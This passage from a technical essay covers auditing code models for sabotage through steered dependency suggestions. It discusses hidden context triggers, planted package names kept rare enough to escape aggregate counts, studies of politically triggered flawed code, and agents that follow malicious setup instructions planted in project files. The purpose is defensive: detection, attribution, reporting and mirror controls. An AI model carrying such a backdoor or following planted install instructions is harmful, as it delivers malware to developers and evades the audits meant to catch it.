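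Removing hashes from requirements.txt is less obvious. If any package in the file has a hash, pip requires one for every package. Deleting a single hash therefore causes an error, but deleting all of them silently turns off the check unless the install command includes `--require-hashes`. A model asked to fix a hash error might delete them all. The auditor should compare the file before and after the change and find out why the hash didn't match.

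Disabled certificate checks often have an innocent explanation too, such as a company proxy that uses its own certificate. The proper fix is to install that certificate.

### Scanning for these settings

SCA tools are designed to identify components, so they are poorly suited to checking settings that affect where components come from. Coverage varies by product, but the table is a reasonable starting point.

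| Setting | What SCA usually sees | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra index | Package names and versions, but often not the source | pip's dry-run report, search for index settings |
| Web address or Git branch | A name, perhaps with no version to match | Search of lockfiles for outside addresses |
| Movable tag | Packages inside a scanned image, and build steps in some tools | OpenSSF Scorecard, zizmor for GitHub Actions, hadolint for Dockerfiles |
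| Script run from the web | Usually nothing | OpenSSF Scorecard, record of the agent's commands |
| Disabled check | Usually nothing | Bandit for Python code, text search |

Tools that monitor company computers for attacks may not help either. As Хакер notes, a trusted agent running pip or npm and downloading from the official registry looks like normal activity on a developer's machine.

The HalluSquatting rates cover repository owners and skills, and Pandex's cover commands from faulty documentation. Neither study measured how often models add an extra index, use a movable tag or disable a check. An auditor who needs a baseline for these can count them in the answers already collected, and do the same for several other models. The auditor should keep a separate count for each server and repository owner, because a total would mix PyTorch's index with one that nobody recognises.

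To prevent downloads from untrusted sources, the organisation can check every address in a model's answer against a list of approved servers and repository owners. A proxy that blocks downloads from unapproved servers also covers commands that an agent runs without saving them. But a proxy that allows GitHub allows both good and bad repositories there, so the organisation still needs to check the repository's owner.

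## Judging whether a suspicious pattern is sabotage

After these checks, an auditor has a short list of odd suggestions, most of which are probably mistakes. Experiments on the model can show that it has an unusual tendency to suggest certain packages or versions, but linking that tendency to a person requires other evidence, such as the registry's records or the training data.

### Removing the context

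Suppose a coding agent has installed a package that nobody on the team recognises. The auditor should first replay the task with everything the agent read at the time, using the same model version and settings. If the package never comes back, removing parts of the context can't explain anything, and the name goes on the watch list. If it does come back, the auditor takes the context apart:

1. Remove the retrieved documents and search results.
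2. Remove the instruction files, such as skills and rules.
3. Remove the tools and the system prompt, which leaves only the developer's request.
4. Put back whichever item seemed responsible, with everything else still removed.

Step 4 shows whether that item is enough by itself. It also helps when two files recommend the same package, since removing only one may change nothing.

The number of replays an auditor needs depends on how often the package appeared at first. If it was in 30% of the answers, 20 answers without it are convincing, because an unchanged model would omit it from all 20 less than once in 1,000 tries. If it was in 2% of the answers, an unchanged model would omit it from all 20 about two times out of three, so the auditor needs about 150 answers.

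An agent that tries to run a nonexistent package can seem to be hallucinating when it is only following a file. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen, describes an npm package name, react-codeshift, that appeared in instructions for agents in 237 GitHub repositories although nobody had ever published the package. Eriksen thinks a language model blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. He traced every copy to one change in October 2025, which added 47 skill files written by a model. The model that invented the name may not have been the one running an agent that later used it.

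A package suggestion that first came from the context can also later come from the weights. If a later model trains on those 237 repositories, it may suggest react-codeshift without reading any skill file. Removing the context would then correctly show that the suggestion comes from the weights, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

Even a bare request may not show how the model behaves on its own, because the company that hosts it can add instructions and filters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the comparison models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive American topics. An auditor should repeat the test on a second host, or run the weights directly if they are public. With a closed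 model, the finding applies to the service as a whole, and only the provider can say which part is responsible.

### Changing the context

If the preference persists in the bare model, the auditor next checks whether it depends on who is asking. As with versions, the auditor repeats the same tasks with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the user's name, the sector, the country or the date.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends a code model 1,000 programming tasks with no background, then the same tasks with a line saying the code is for a hospital.

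| Context | Answers with package X | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.05% to 0.7% |
| Hospital | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

If mentioning a hospital made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in 5 million such comparisons. Even if the auditor made 5,000 comparisons, by testing 250 packages in 20 contexts, the chance of finding a gap like this somewhere would be only about 1 in 1,000. So mentioning a hospital almost certainly changes how often the model suggests package X. The size of the change is less certain, because the estimated factor of 15 depends on just two neutral answers.

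The calculation also assumes 1,000 separate tasks. If the auditor had instead run 100 tasks ten times each, and three tasks had produced all 30 suggestions, the wording of those three tasks could easily have caused the pattern by accident.

The table doesn't show why the hospital matters. Package X might read a medical file format, or a popular course for hospital programmers might use it. The auditor can check which tasks produced the 30 answers. A medical package makes sense for a task about patient records, but it's hard to see why a hospital would need a different package for resizing images.

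Auditors can also test similar contexts. An ordinary association with medicine should extend to clinics and doctors' surgeries, so an effect that appears only with one hospital's exact name would be more suspicious. A broader effect could still be sabotage, since a saboteur could target the whole sector. Auditors should also test other companies' models on the same pair of contexts, because those models would probably share a preference that came from a well-known course.

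Naming a country or date in the prompt can also change a model's suggestions for innocent reasons. Developers in some countries routinely download from a local mirror of PyPI, so naming one of those countries may add the mirror's URL to the answer. An early date should produce older versions. The auditor should compare versions and sources as well as package names, because a context could change only the version.

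A second team should then repeat the comparison with new tasks. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) used a similar design to look for flawed code. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to reproduce the effect and could not, possibly because the original post left out details of the experiment. Package names are easier to count than security flaws, but that team still needs the exact prompts and the rules for extracting names.

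At the average cost per answer in Churilov's study, 1,000 answers in each of 20 contexts would come to a little over $100.

### Why totals hide a rare planted name

A saboteur who wants to stay hidden can make the model suggest a planted package very rarely. Suppose an audit collects 40,000 answers, of which 4,000 are for hospitals, and the model suggests a planted, unregistered name once in every 1,000 hospital answers. The planted name would then appear four times in the 40,000 answers.

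In Churilov's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times in about 40,000 answers. Four mentions of a planted name would raise that total by 0.4% and the mention rate from 3.63% to 3.64%. Rerunning the same test would typically change the total by about 33 through chance alone, so comparing totals could not detect the planted name.

Counting by name helps a little, but the auditor has to count by name and context together. Haiku's 1,098 mentions were spread over 605 names, an average of fewer than two each, so a name with four is above average but not remarkable.

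Suppose the auditor had assigned the 40,000 answers at random to ten contexts of 4,000 each. If a name mentioned four times has nothing to do with the context, the chance that all four mentions fall in the same context is 1 in 1,000. But with 605 names and 1,098 mentions, up to 164 names could have four or more mentions, so the chance that at least one would cluster like this by accident could be about 15%.

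The cluster is therefore a reason to collect more data. Another 10,000 hospital answers should contain the planted name about ten times, and 10,000 neutral answers should contain it rarely or never. Random assignment matters because invented names naturally cluster by subject. A made-up PDF library will appear almost entirely in answers about PDFs, so that pattern isn't evidence of sabotage.

An audit can also easily miss rare names. If a name appears on average once per 1,000 relevant answers, an audit of 4,000 relevant answers has about a 2% chance of missing it, and an audit of 1,000 has a 37% chance.

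### When somebody registered the package

The registry gives the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers, starting with the date of the package.

| First published | How the model could know the name |
|---|---|
| Before the model's training data ended | It could have learned the name in the ordinary way |
| Between the end of the training data and the release | Later fine-tuning could have taught it the name, or it invented a name that somebody also found in an older model |
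| After the release | It invented the name or somebody planted it, and anyone could then have collected it from the model's answers |

The middle period deserves the most attention because the public could not yet question the model. A publisher who chose the exact name the model later suggested may therefore have had inside knowledge. Before concluding this, the auditor should ask older models the same question, since different models often invent the same names.

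A package name registered after the model's release fits slopsquatting better than sabotage, although a saboteur could also wait to register it. Churilov found that about 1% of invented names were registered within six months, so such registrations do happen without any tampering.

When a model wrongly suggests a very old package, there is usually an innocent explanation. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which models confuse with the PDF library tabula-py. Its last release was in November 2012, long before anyone could have registered it to exploit a code model. The suggestion is still wrong, but the package itself gives no evidence of sabotage.

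### Who owns the package and who gains

The owner's identity is harder to establish. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of package names invented by two Llama models, trained a classifier to spot suspicious PyPI packages. The classifier relied mostly on the number of maintainers and on whether the package linked to GitHub. The study acknowledges that the maintainer count was almost always zero, because PyPI's public data service doesn't show maintainers to outsiders. It also acknowledges that attackers could fake the other signals. The classifier flagged at least 30 registered names, but nobody had inspected those packages.

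A recent change of owner is worth noting but can be legitimate. *CHASE* (2026) points out that PyPI's policy lets new owners take over the names of unmaintained packages.

The named owner may also be a victim. In August 2026 Sonatype found six npm packages with the same malware, three of which seemed to be legitimate packages whose publishing accounts had been hijacked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet*. Even a signed build record can name the wrong party. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified trusted GitHub repositories by name alone. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often claim the old name and publish new versions of the package, with a valid record that named the stranger's repository. GitHub has since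 shipped fixes, and nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. An auditor examining an older release should check when the repository was created and whether it has changed hands.

Links between accounts are often more informative than the accounts themselves. Researchers connected 77 fake extensions from seemingly unrelated accounts on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor extensions, because they all sent data to one domain. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) reports that somebody had registered the domain 11 days before the first upload. In the npm case, the link was a cryptocurrency wallet from which the malware read its instructions. A shared server or wallet is better evidence of a link than similar code, which anyone can copy.

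The auditor should then ask what the owner gains from an installation. The owner may want to steal passwords, but security researchers also publish packages that report back to them, hoping for a reward from the affected company. Google (2022) thought researchers had probably published most of the dependency confusion and typosquatting packages it had detected, since the packages usually sent back little more than the machine's name. OpenSourceMalware attributes between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV from October 2024 to January 2025 to such researchers. So a malware record doesn't prove criminal intent. Researchers who collect rewards also have no need to tamper with a model that already invents package names they can register.

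### Testing the innocent explanations

**Defensive registration.** PyPI's bs4 package would look odd to an auditor who didn't know its history, because its files total 1.9 kB and have no build provenance. Programs import BeautifulSoup as `bs4`, so a model can easily mistake the import name for the install name. According to PyPI, bs4 is a dummy package that keeps others from taking the name, and users should install beautifulsoup4 instead. Eriksen registered react-codeshift for the same reason. The auditor can inspect such a package and contact its publisher, but should check it again later because its owner could add code at any time.

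Download counts can show whether anyone uses a placeholder package. Eriksen says an unused new package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. His got about 74, then one to four a day. He attributes the later downloads to agents, which is plausible, but the counts don't show who downloaded the package.

The model may have learned the package's name from a popular tutorial that many people copied. Even official documentation can be wrong. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen found that a database library's instructions included a command to run a package that did not exist. The auditor can search for pages that used the name before the model's training cutoff, and check whether other models suggest it. Finding a tutorial explains the model's behaviour, but somebody may have written the tutorial to cause that behaviour. The tutorial needs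 investigating if its author also owns the package, or if many similar pages appeared within a few days.

The model may suggest an old name because **the package was renamed** after most of the training data was written. If so, the project's release notes should mention the change, and the last releases under the old name should contain much the same code as the first under the new one. The current owner of the old name still matters, because someone else may have acquired it.

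### What the training data could add

The provider can look for the training examples that taught the model its preference. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for a similar purpose. Given a harmful answer, a language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour. The system then finds the training examples whose code is most similar, and a language model judges whether each one contains the same unsafe logic. Most of the attacks they tested used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones.

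They report high accuracy, but they tested on flawed code and assumed the harmful answer came from poisoning. A package name should be easier to trace, because a text search would find it unless the attacker had split or disguised it. If 25 examples recommended the package and all came from one contractor, that would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than anything in the model's answers, though the contractor could still have copied them from a bad tutorial.

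An outside auditor rarely has access to the training data, even when the weights are public. The auditor can instead ask the provider to search the data for just the package name and report where each example came from and when.

### A scale of evidence

The following scale is a practical suggestion rather than an established standard. It concerns sabotage of the model. The last column gives the strongest wording the evidence supports.

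| Level | Evidence | Wording for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The suggestion is wrong or unsafe, but it doesn't recur or other models make it too | Unexplained error |
| 2 | It recurs on new tasks with the context removed, and other models rarely make it | Unusual preference |
| 3 | It also depends on a detail that should not matter, a second team has confirmed this, and the innocent explanations have failed | Possible hidden trigger |
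| 4 | The preference is at least at level 2, the package is harmful, and its dates or owner's connections suggest advance knowledge of the model's behaviour | Probable sabotage |
| 5 | Training data, access logs or messages show who planted the preference and connect that person to the package | Strong evidence of intent |

A constant preference can go directly from level 2 to level 4 because it has no trigger to find. The model's answers alone can't take a finding beyond level 3, because collecting more of them makes the pattern more certain but doesn't identify a motive.

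Package X from the hospital example would start at level 2 once new tasks had confirmed the model's preference for it and other models had not shown the same preference. If the auditor then found that X had been able to read a medical file format for six years and that a hospital programming course recommended it, the auditor would remove the finding from the scale. If instead X contained malware, had appeared a month before the model's release and shared a server with other malicious packages, the finding would reach level 4. Malware in a package that first appeared months after the release would show that somebody was attacking users, but the finding about the model would stay at level 2 or 3.

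When the cause is an instruction file or a document, the auditor can examine its history. A repository usually records which account added the recommendation and when, though the account may have been hijacked. This record makes tampering easier to establish than in a model's weights.

### Reporting without publishing usable names

An auditor who finds malware in a package should report it immediately, however strong or weak the evidence about the model is. Before reporting it, they should save the package files, the registry's data and the model's original answers, because the registry may delete the package along with its dates.

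PyPI takes reports at security@pypi.org. For npm, Churilov found that the security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that the support portal sent him to a reward programme that didn't suit his findings. A security company such as Socket, which reviewed his list, is an alternative. Once a package is confirmed as malicious, the OpenSSF's Malicious Packages repository can spread the warning. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) describes it as a system for collecting and publishing such reports across registries. Because the reports are published, it's the wrong place to report a name that nobody has registered yet.

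Auditors should report unregistered names privately to the registry, which may be able to block them. PyPI told Churilov that its existing rules still allowed people to register 41 of the names he had sent. An auditor could also register a name as a placeholder, as Eriksen did, but should first record that the name was unregistered, because later checks will find a package there.

The auditor should report anything at level 2 or above to the model's provider. The report must include the prompts, the model identifier, the settings, the counts for each context and the innocent explanations that the auditor tested. Reports at level 3 or above should go to the provider's security team rather than to the people who trained the model, in case one of them is responsible. If developers in the auditor's own organisation are receiving a harmful package, the organisation should block it without waiting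 for the provider to reply.

An answer may take a long time. Bloom Security, which found the npm publishing flaw, reported it on 6 June 2026 and received confirmation three days later. Bloom says it heard nothing after 8 July despite six follow-ups, and GitHub announced its change on 2 October. It makes sense to agree on a publication date at the start and to keep a record of every message.

A public report can give rates, categories and the method without listing the package names. Churilov's final version prints examples only from npm scopes that already have owners. Publishing plain hashes of the names would not hide them well, because an attacker could guess likely names, hash them and look for matches.

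The list also needs to stay out of any repository that may become public. After Churilov's accidental release, the file was removed from the current version of his repository but stayed in the history, and a stranger's copy still contains it.

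## Is steering dependencies quieter than writing flawed code?

A saboteur who controls a model's weights could train it to write code with security flaws instead of suggesting bad packages. Which is harder to detect depends largely on how defenders check the model's output. In a single answer, a bad dependency is usually harder for a reviewer to spot than flawed code. Across thousands of answers, the dependency tends to be easier to spot, because package names are easy to count and flaws can take many forms.

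No published study appears to have compared how often people or tools detect steered dependencies with how often they detect flawed code, so any answer relies on argument. Researchers have studied each channel separately, but their tasks and measures differ too much to compare the detection rates.

### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence that a model may write worse code for certain users comes from a November 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, by running the published weights directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't affect the results.

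The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. For each task, they varied only the system prompt, which said who the code was for, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 such prompts and collected five answers to each combination of task and prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. A language model then judged the security of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. To check this judge, a person scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

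When the prompt had no added phrase, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, the highest CrowdStrike reports for any variation. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the rise from 19% to 27.2% is 43%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

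CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the explanation may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one subject has harmful side effects elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's positions may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which may have made its code worse. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

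In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the security site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike cherry-picked its results. CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one very specific scenario, and Uren assumes that the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general were less striking.

The numbers give some support to his suspicion. Each variation received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a difference this large in about 3% of comparisons, and the study made about 120. CrowdStrike says several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't describe the test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons.

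Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports an earlier figure from the same research: nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. The OECD's incident database entry, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), dates from 17 September, two months before CrowdStrike published its method. CrowdStrike's November post gives no rate for the Islamic State, so readers can't check the larger figure against it.

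### Attempts to repeat the result

The failed replication by gersonkroiz compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control, using five answers to each of 20 tasks per group. The team saw no noticeable difference, but with 100 answers per group, a real rise from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. The team also saw no noticeable difference on 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a public set of security tests scored by static analysis.

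In the replication, the judge rated about 85% of R1's answers vulnerable even without a trigger, which leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate. One commenter read the answers and agreed with the judge. The two teams tested the same model but got baselines of 19% and 85%, presumably because they used different tasks and different standards for what counts as vulnerable.

A related test used industries instead of political subjects. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) used nine neutrally worded coding tasks and versions of them reworded for eight sectors, such as healthcare and nuclear power. Static analysers flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from sector prompts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

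This barely tests CrowdStrike's claim, because R1 returned code for only 10 of its 45 neutral requests. The researchers also used Amazon's copy of R1, and *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that this copy didn't give R1's unusual answers on Chinese topics.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested other models with demographic descriptions of the user and found no concentration of flaws under any description. However, its scanner flagged fewer than 0.2% of the outputs, too few for a useful comparison.

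CrowdStrike measured flaws in code, not choices of packages or versions. One of its executives, Adam Meyers, called the result a "supply-chain risk", according to Cyber Daily, but he meant that the model itself is a risky component. Nobody has published the same experiment with package names, although it would avoid the argument about what counts as vulnerable.

### What a reviewer can see in one answer

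A model that suggests a malicious package can still write faultless code itself. Reviewers often miss flaws in code, though, which makes this a smaller advantage over writing flawed code.

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tampered with ChatGPT through a user's account settings or a browser extension, so that developers received deliberately flawed code. Of 21 participants with programming and security experience, 17 didn't notice the flaws. The study is small, and the attackers were outsiders who didn't change the model's weights, but reviewers would face much the same task if the flaws came from the weights.

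*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a study in which 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program either way, and many didn't realise this, even though they knew the researchers would evaluate security.

Automated tools miss flaws too. Two static analysers flagged nothing in 90 programs from six categories, but when Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked those programs by hand, they found flaws in 24. Of the 15 programs that displayed user input on a web page, 14 were vulnerable.

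Still, a skilled reviewer could have found all of these flaws by reading the code, but would have to open a package to find malware in it. Even the developers of popular packages don't review every change. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Only 9.0% of the packages had all ten updates fully reviewed. The people who install a package probably read even less of its code.

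The package name remains visible. Liu and colleagues argue that reviewers can often spot a package recommendation in an instruction file if it is unrelated to the file's purpose. They didn't test this with reviewers, and a package that suits the task would attract less attention.

### Whether coding agents would notice

An agent from another company could act as a second reviewer, but current agents check very little before installing software. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave three models copies of six research projects to install. Most copies contained evidence of where the software came from, such as a signature or a signed build record, and some of the signatures came from the wrong person. In 1,920 trials, the models opened any of this evidence only nine times before installing and never ran a command to verify it, so the wrong signatures made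 no difference.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted bad instructions in ordinary project files and asked agents to set up the projects. They tested nine combinations of a model and a coding tool. The table pools results for six of their attacks, and an agent gets credit only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything.

| Bad instruction | Runs in which the agent caught it |
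|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Version with a known CVE | 0 of 270 |
| Extra index hidden in requirements.txt | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Untrusted index at an outside web address | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Build file that changes pip's settings | 30 of 90 (33%) |

Results varied widely between agents. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught everything in the table except the vulnerable versions, while the Cursor agent caught none of the last four attacks. The same model sometimes did well in one tool and badly in another.

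These models had not been tampered with and were reading someone else's bad instructions. A sabotaged model probably wouldn't flag its own suggestion, so the results matter mainly for whether a separate agent would stop it. They suggest that a saboteur could get past that agent more easily with versions and settings than with misspelled package names. None of the attacks used a malicious package with a respectable name of its own, which would give an agent the fewest clues.

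In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one vulnerable version in 2 of 10 runs by default, and in all 10 when instructed to check versions against known CVEs. Instructions about untrusted sources had no effect on whether vulnerable versions were refused, so a reviewing agent needs a separate instruction for each kind of problem.

### What a count across many answers can see

Steering dependencies loses much of its advantage over writing flawed code once an auditor has thousands of answers. If a trigger makes a model add something harmful to 1% of its answers, the number of answers the auditor needs to detect it depends on what the model adds.

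| What the model adds | Answers needed with the trigger, and again without it |
|---|---|
| One package that it never suggests otherwise | about 800 |
| The same, when the auditor has to check 1,000 packages | about 2,000 |
| A security flaw that raises the overall rate from 19% to 20% | about 25,000 |

Each figure gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The last figure also assumes an error-free judge, but CrowdStrike's judge was wrong about 9% of the time. A text search for a package name has no comparable source of error.

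The comparison overstates a little how hard flawed code is to detect, because an auditor can sort flaws by type. If the model always added the same rare mistake, it might be nearly as easy to count as a package name. A saboteur could also make steering harder to detect by spreading the suggestions over several packages. Neither count would reveal the sabotage if the auditor doesn't test a context that triggers it.

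A malicious package is also public, so anyone can download and examine it. Once a registry removes it, nobody can install it from there. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of litellm released in March in under three hours. The saboteur then needs another package that the model already suggests, because they can't easily change the weights of a released model. Nobody can remove a flaw from generated code in this way. Thousands of projects, many of them private, may contain slightly different versions of the flaw, and somebody has to find and repair each one.

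On the other hand, a saboteur needs fewer successes with a malicious package than with flawed code, because the package can run on the developer's machine and steal passwords straight away. To exploit a flaw in generated code, the attacker must find out where the program is running and be able to reach the flaw. A saboteur who needs only a few victims can make the malicious suggestion very rare, which makes it harder to detect by counting the packages a model suggests.

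### The answer for each kind of dependency

These arguments apply unevenly to the four kinds of bad suggestion.

| | Invented name | Old version | Attacker's real package | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary mistake | Usually | Usually | Only if it suits the task | Often for a movable tag, rarely for an unknown server |
| Harm can arrive after the audit | Yes | Only if the flaw isn't public yet | Yes | Yes |
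| Easy to count | Yes | Yes, among many innocent cases | Yes | Yes, if the auditor saved the settings |
| Leaves a trail outside the model | Once somebody registers it | No | Yes | Usually a domain or an account |
| One removal protects everyone | Once somebody registers it | Rarely | Yes | Only if the host removes the source |
| SCA finds it | After a malware report | Yes, if the flaw is public | After a malware report | Usually not |

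Invented package names are probably easier to notice than flawed code. Until somebody registers the name, every attempt to install the package fails and the developer sees the error, while a program with a security flaw usually runs normally. Registering the name lets the installation succeed but leaves a record that can be traced. The saboteur's main protection is that ordinary models also invent names, so an invented name is weak evidence of sabotage.

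Suggesting an **old version** is very quiet if the organisation doesn't use SCA. Agents rarely refuse old versions unless told to check (none did in the 270 runs of Bagmar and Saraf's main test), ordinary models suggest them constantly, and the saboteur doesn't need to register anything. If the organisation does use SCA, a publicly known flaw in a third-party package is much easier to find than a new flaw in the project's own code.

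Old versions may also stand out more in real projects than tests of bare models suggest. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes in real projects, in which coding agents chose a known-vulnerable version 2.46% of the time and people 1.64%. At the agents' base rate, seeing one vulnerable version could multiply the odds of sabotage by up to 41, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.4 in PinTrace. If sabotage is very rare, it would still be unlikely after one such choice, but a model that kept choosing vulnerable versions would soon look unusual.

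SCA can't report a flaw that only the saboteur knows about. But such a flaw is probably in the newest release too, so most users would get it without any steering. Pinning an old version helps the saboteur mainly after a fix comes out, and SCA may soon be able to find the flaw at that point.

**A real package controlled by the attacker** is the hardest case to catch when reviewing a single answer. The name exists, SCA passes it, and the package may contain nothing harmful at the time of the audit, whereas flawed code contains its flaw as soon as the model writes it. But the model's preference for the package is already present during the audit, auditors can easily count how often the model suggests it, and the package has a public history. This channel therefore seems harder to detect than flawed code in a brief attack on a few targets, but easier to detect in one that has to last for years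 across many users.

**Configuration** falls somewhere in between. Most agents missed the bad indexes, and SCA often ignores where a package comes from. But an extra index must include a server address, and auditors can count an unfamiliar address that keeps appearing in one model's answers as easily as they can count a package name. A movable tag looks far less suspicious, but the saboteur must also control the publisher's account or the repository to exploit it.

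### Approved lists and internal mirrors

An organisation can block many bad dependencies without knowing whether the model is sabotaged. It keeps a list of approved packages, ideally with exact versions and file hashes. It runs a private registry (an internal mirror) with copies of the approved files, and configures every developer's machine, build server and agent to install from there. A firewall blocks the public registries, so a model can't bypass the list by writing a command that installs from one of them.

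Some products described as mirrors are caching proxies, which fetch any package from PyPI or npm the first time somebody asks for it. A caching proxy without an approved list will deliver the attacker's package like any other. To find out whether an organisation's mirror blocks unapproved packages, the auditor can try to install a harmless public package that the organisation hasn't approved.

A strict mirror affects the four kinds of suggestion differently:

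- An invented name isn't in the mirror, so the installation fails even if an attacker has registered the name publicly. The failed request also appears in the mirror's log.
- An old version fails only if the organisation approves individual versions. A list of package names alone would let it through.
- An attacker's package fails unless somebody approves it. The weak point is the person who handles requests, because a developer may ask for the package on the model's recommendation, and an early version may be harmless. Each later release needs its own approval, however, so malware added afterwards doesn't arrive automatically.
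- An extra index fails at the firewall. Git repositories, container images and installation scripts need their own rules, since they don't come from a package registry.

The mirror also keeps its copies of a package after the public registry removes it. Somebody has to check the stored files against new advisories and delete the bad ones, or the organisation may keep installing malware that the registry has already removed.

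Lockfiles with hashes protect only the packages that a project already uses, because a model that adds a new package can update the lockfile in the same change. The build should install exactly what the lockfile lists, and a person should approve any change to the lockfile.

Organisations that can't maintain a mirror can check each command before it runs. Bagmar and Saraf propose allowing PyPI, with warnings about known CVEs, and private registries that the organisation has configured, and blocking any other index until a person confirms it. They found no agent or package manager with such rules built in. Their prototype, about 400 lines of Python for Claude Code, also checks names, package ages and versions. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages.

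The result is encouraging, but the prototype was designed with those attacks in mind. It also reads only `pip install` commands, so it misses `uv sync`, which installs a project's dependencies without naming them in the command. A mirror doesn't have this gap because it controls the downloads. The prototype's checks also might not stop an attacker's package that has been on PyPI for a year under an ordinary name, whereas an approved list would block it by default.

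There is no equivalent list for the code that a model writes, because nearly every program is new. A strict mirror therefore closes much of the dependency channel, but a sabotaged model could still write flawed code or use an approved package unsafely, for example by calling the requests library with certificate checks turned off.
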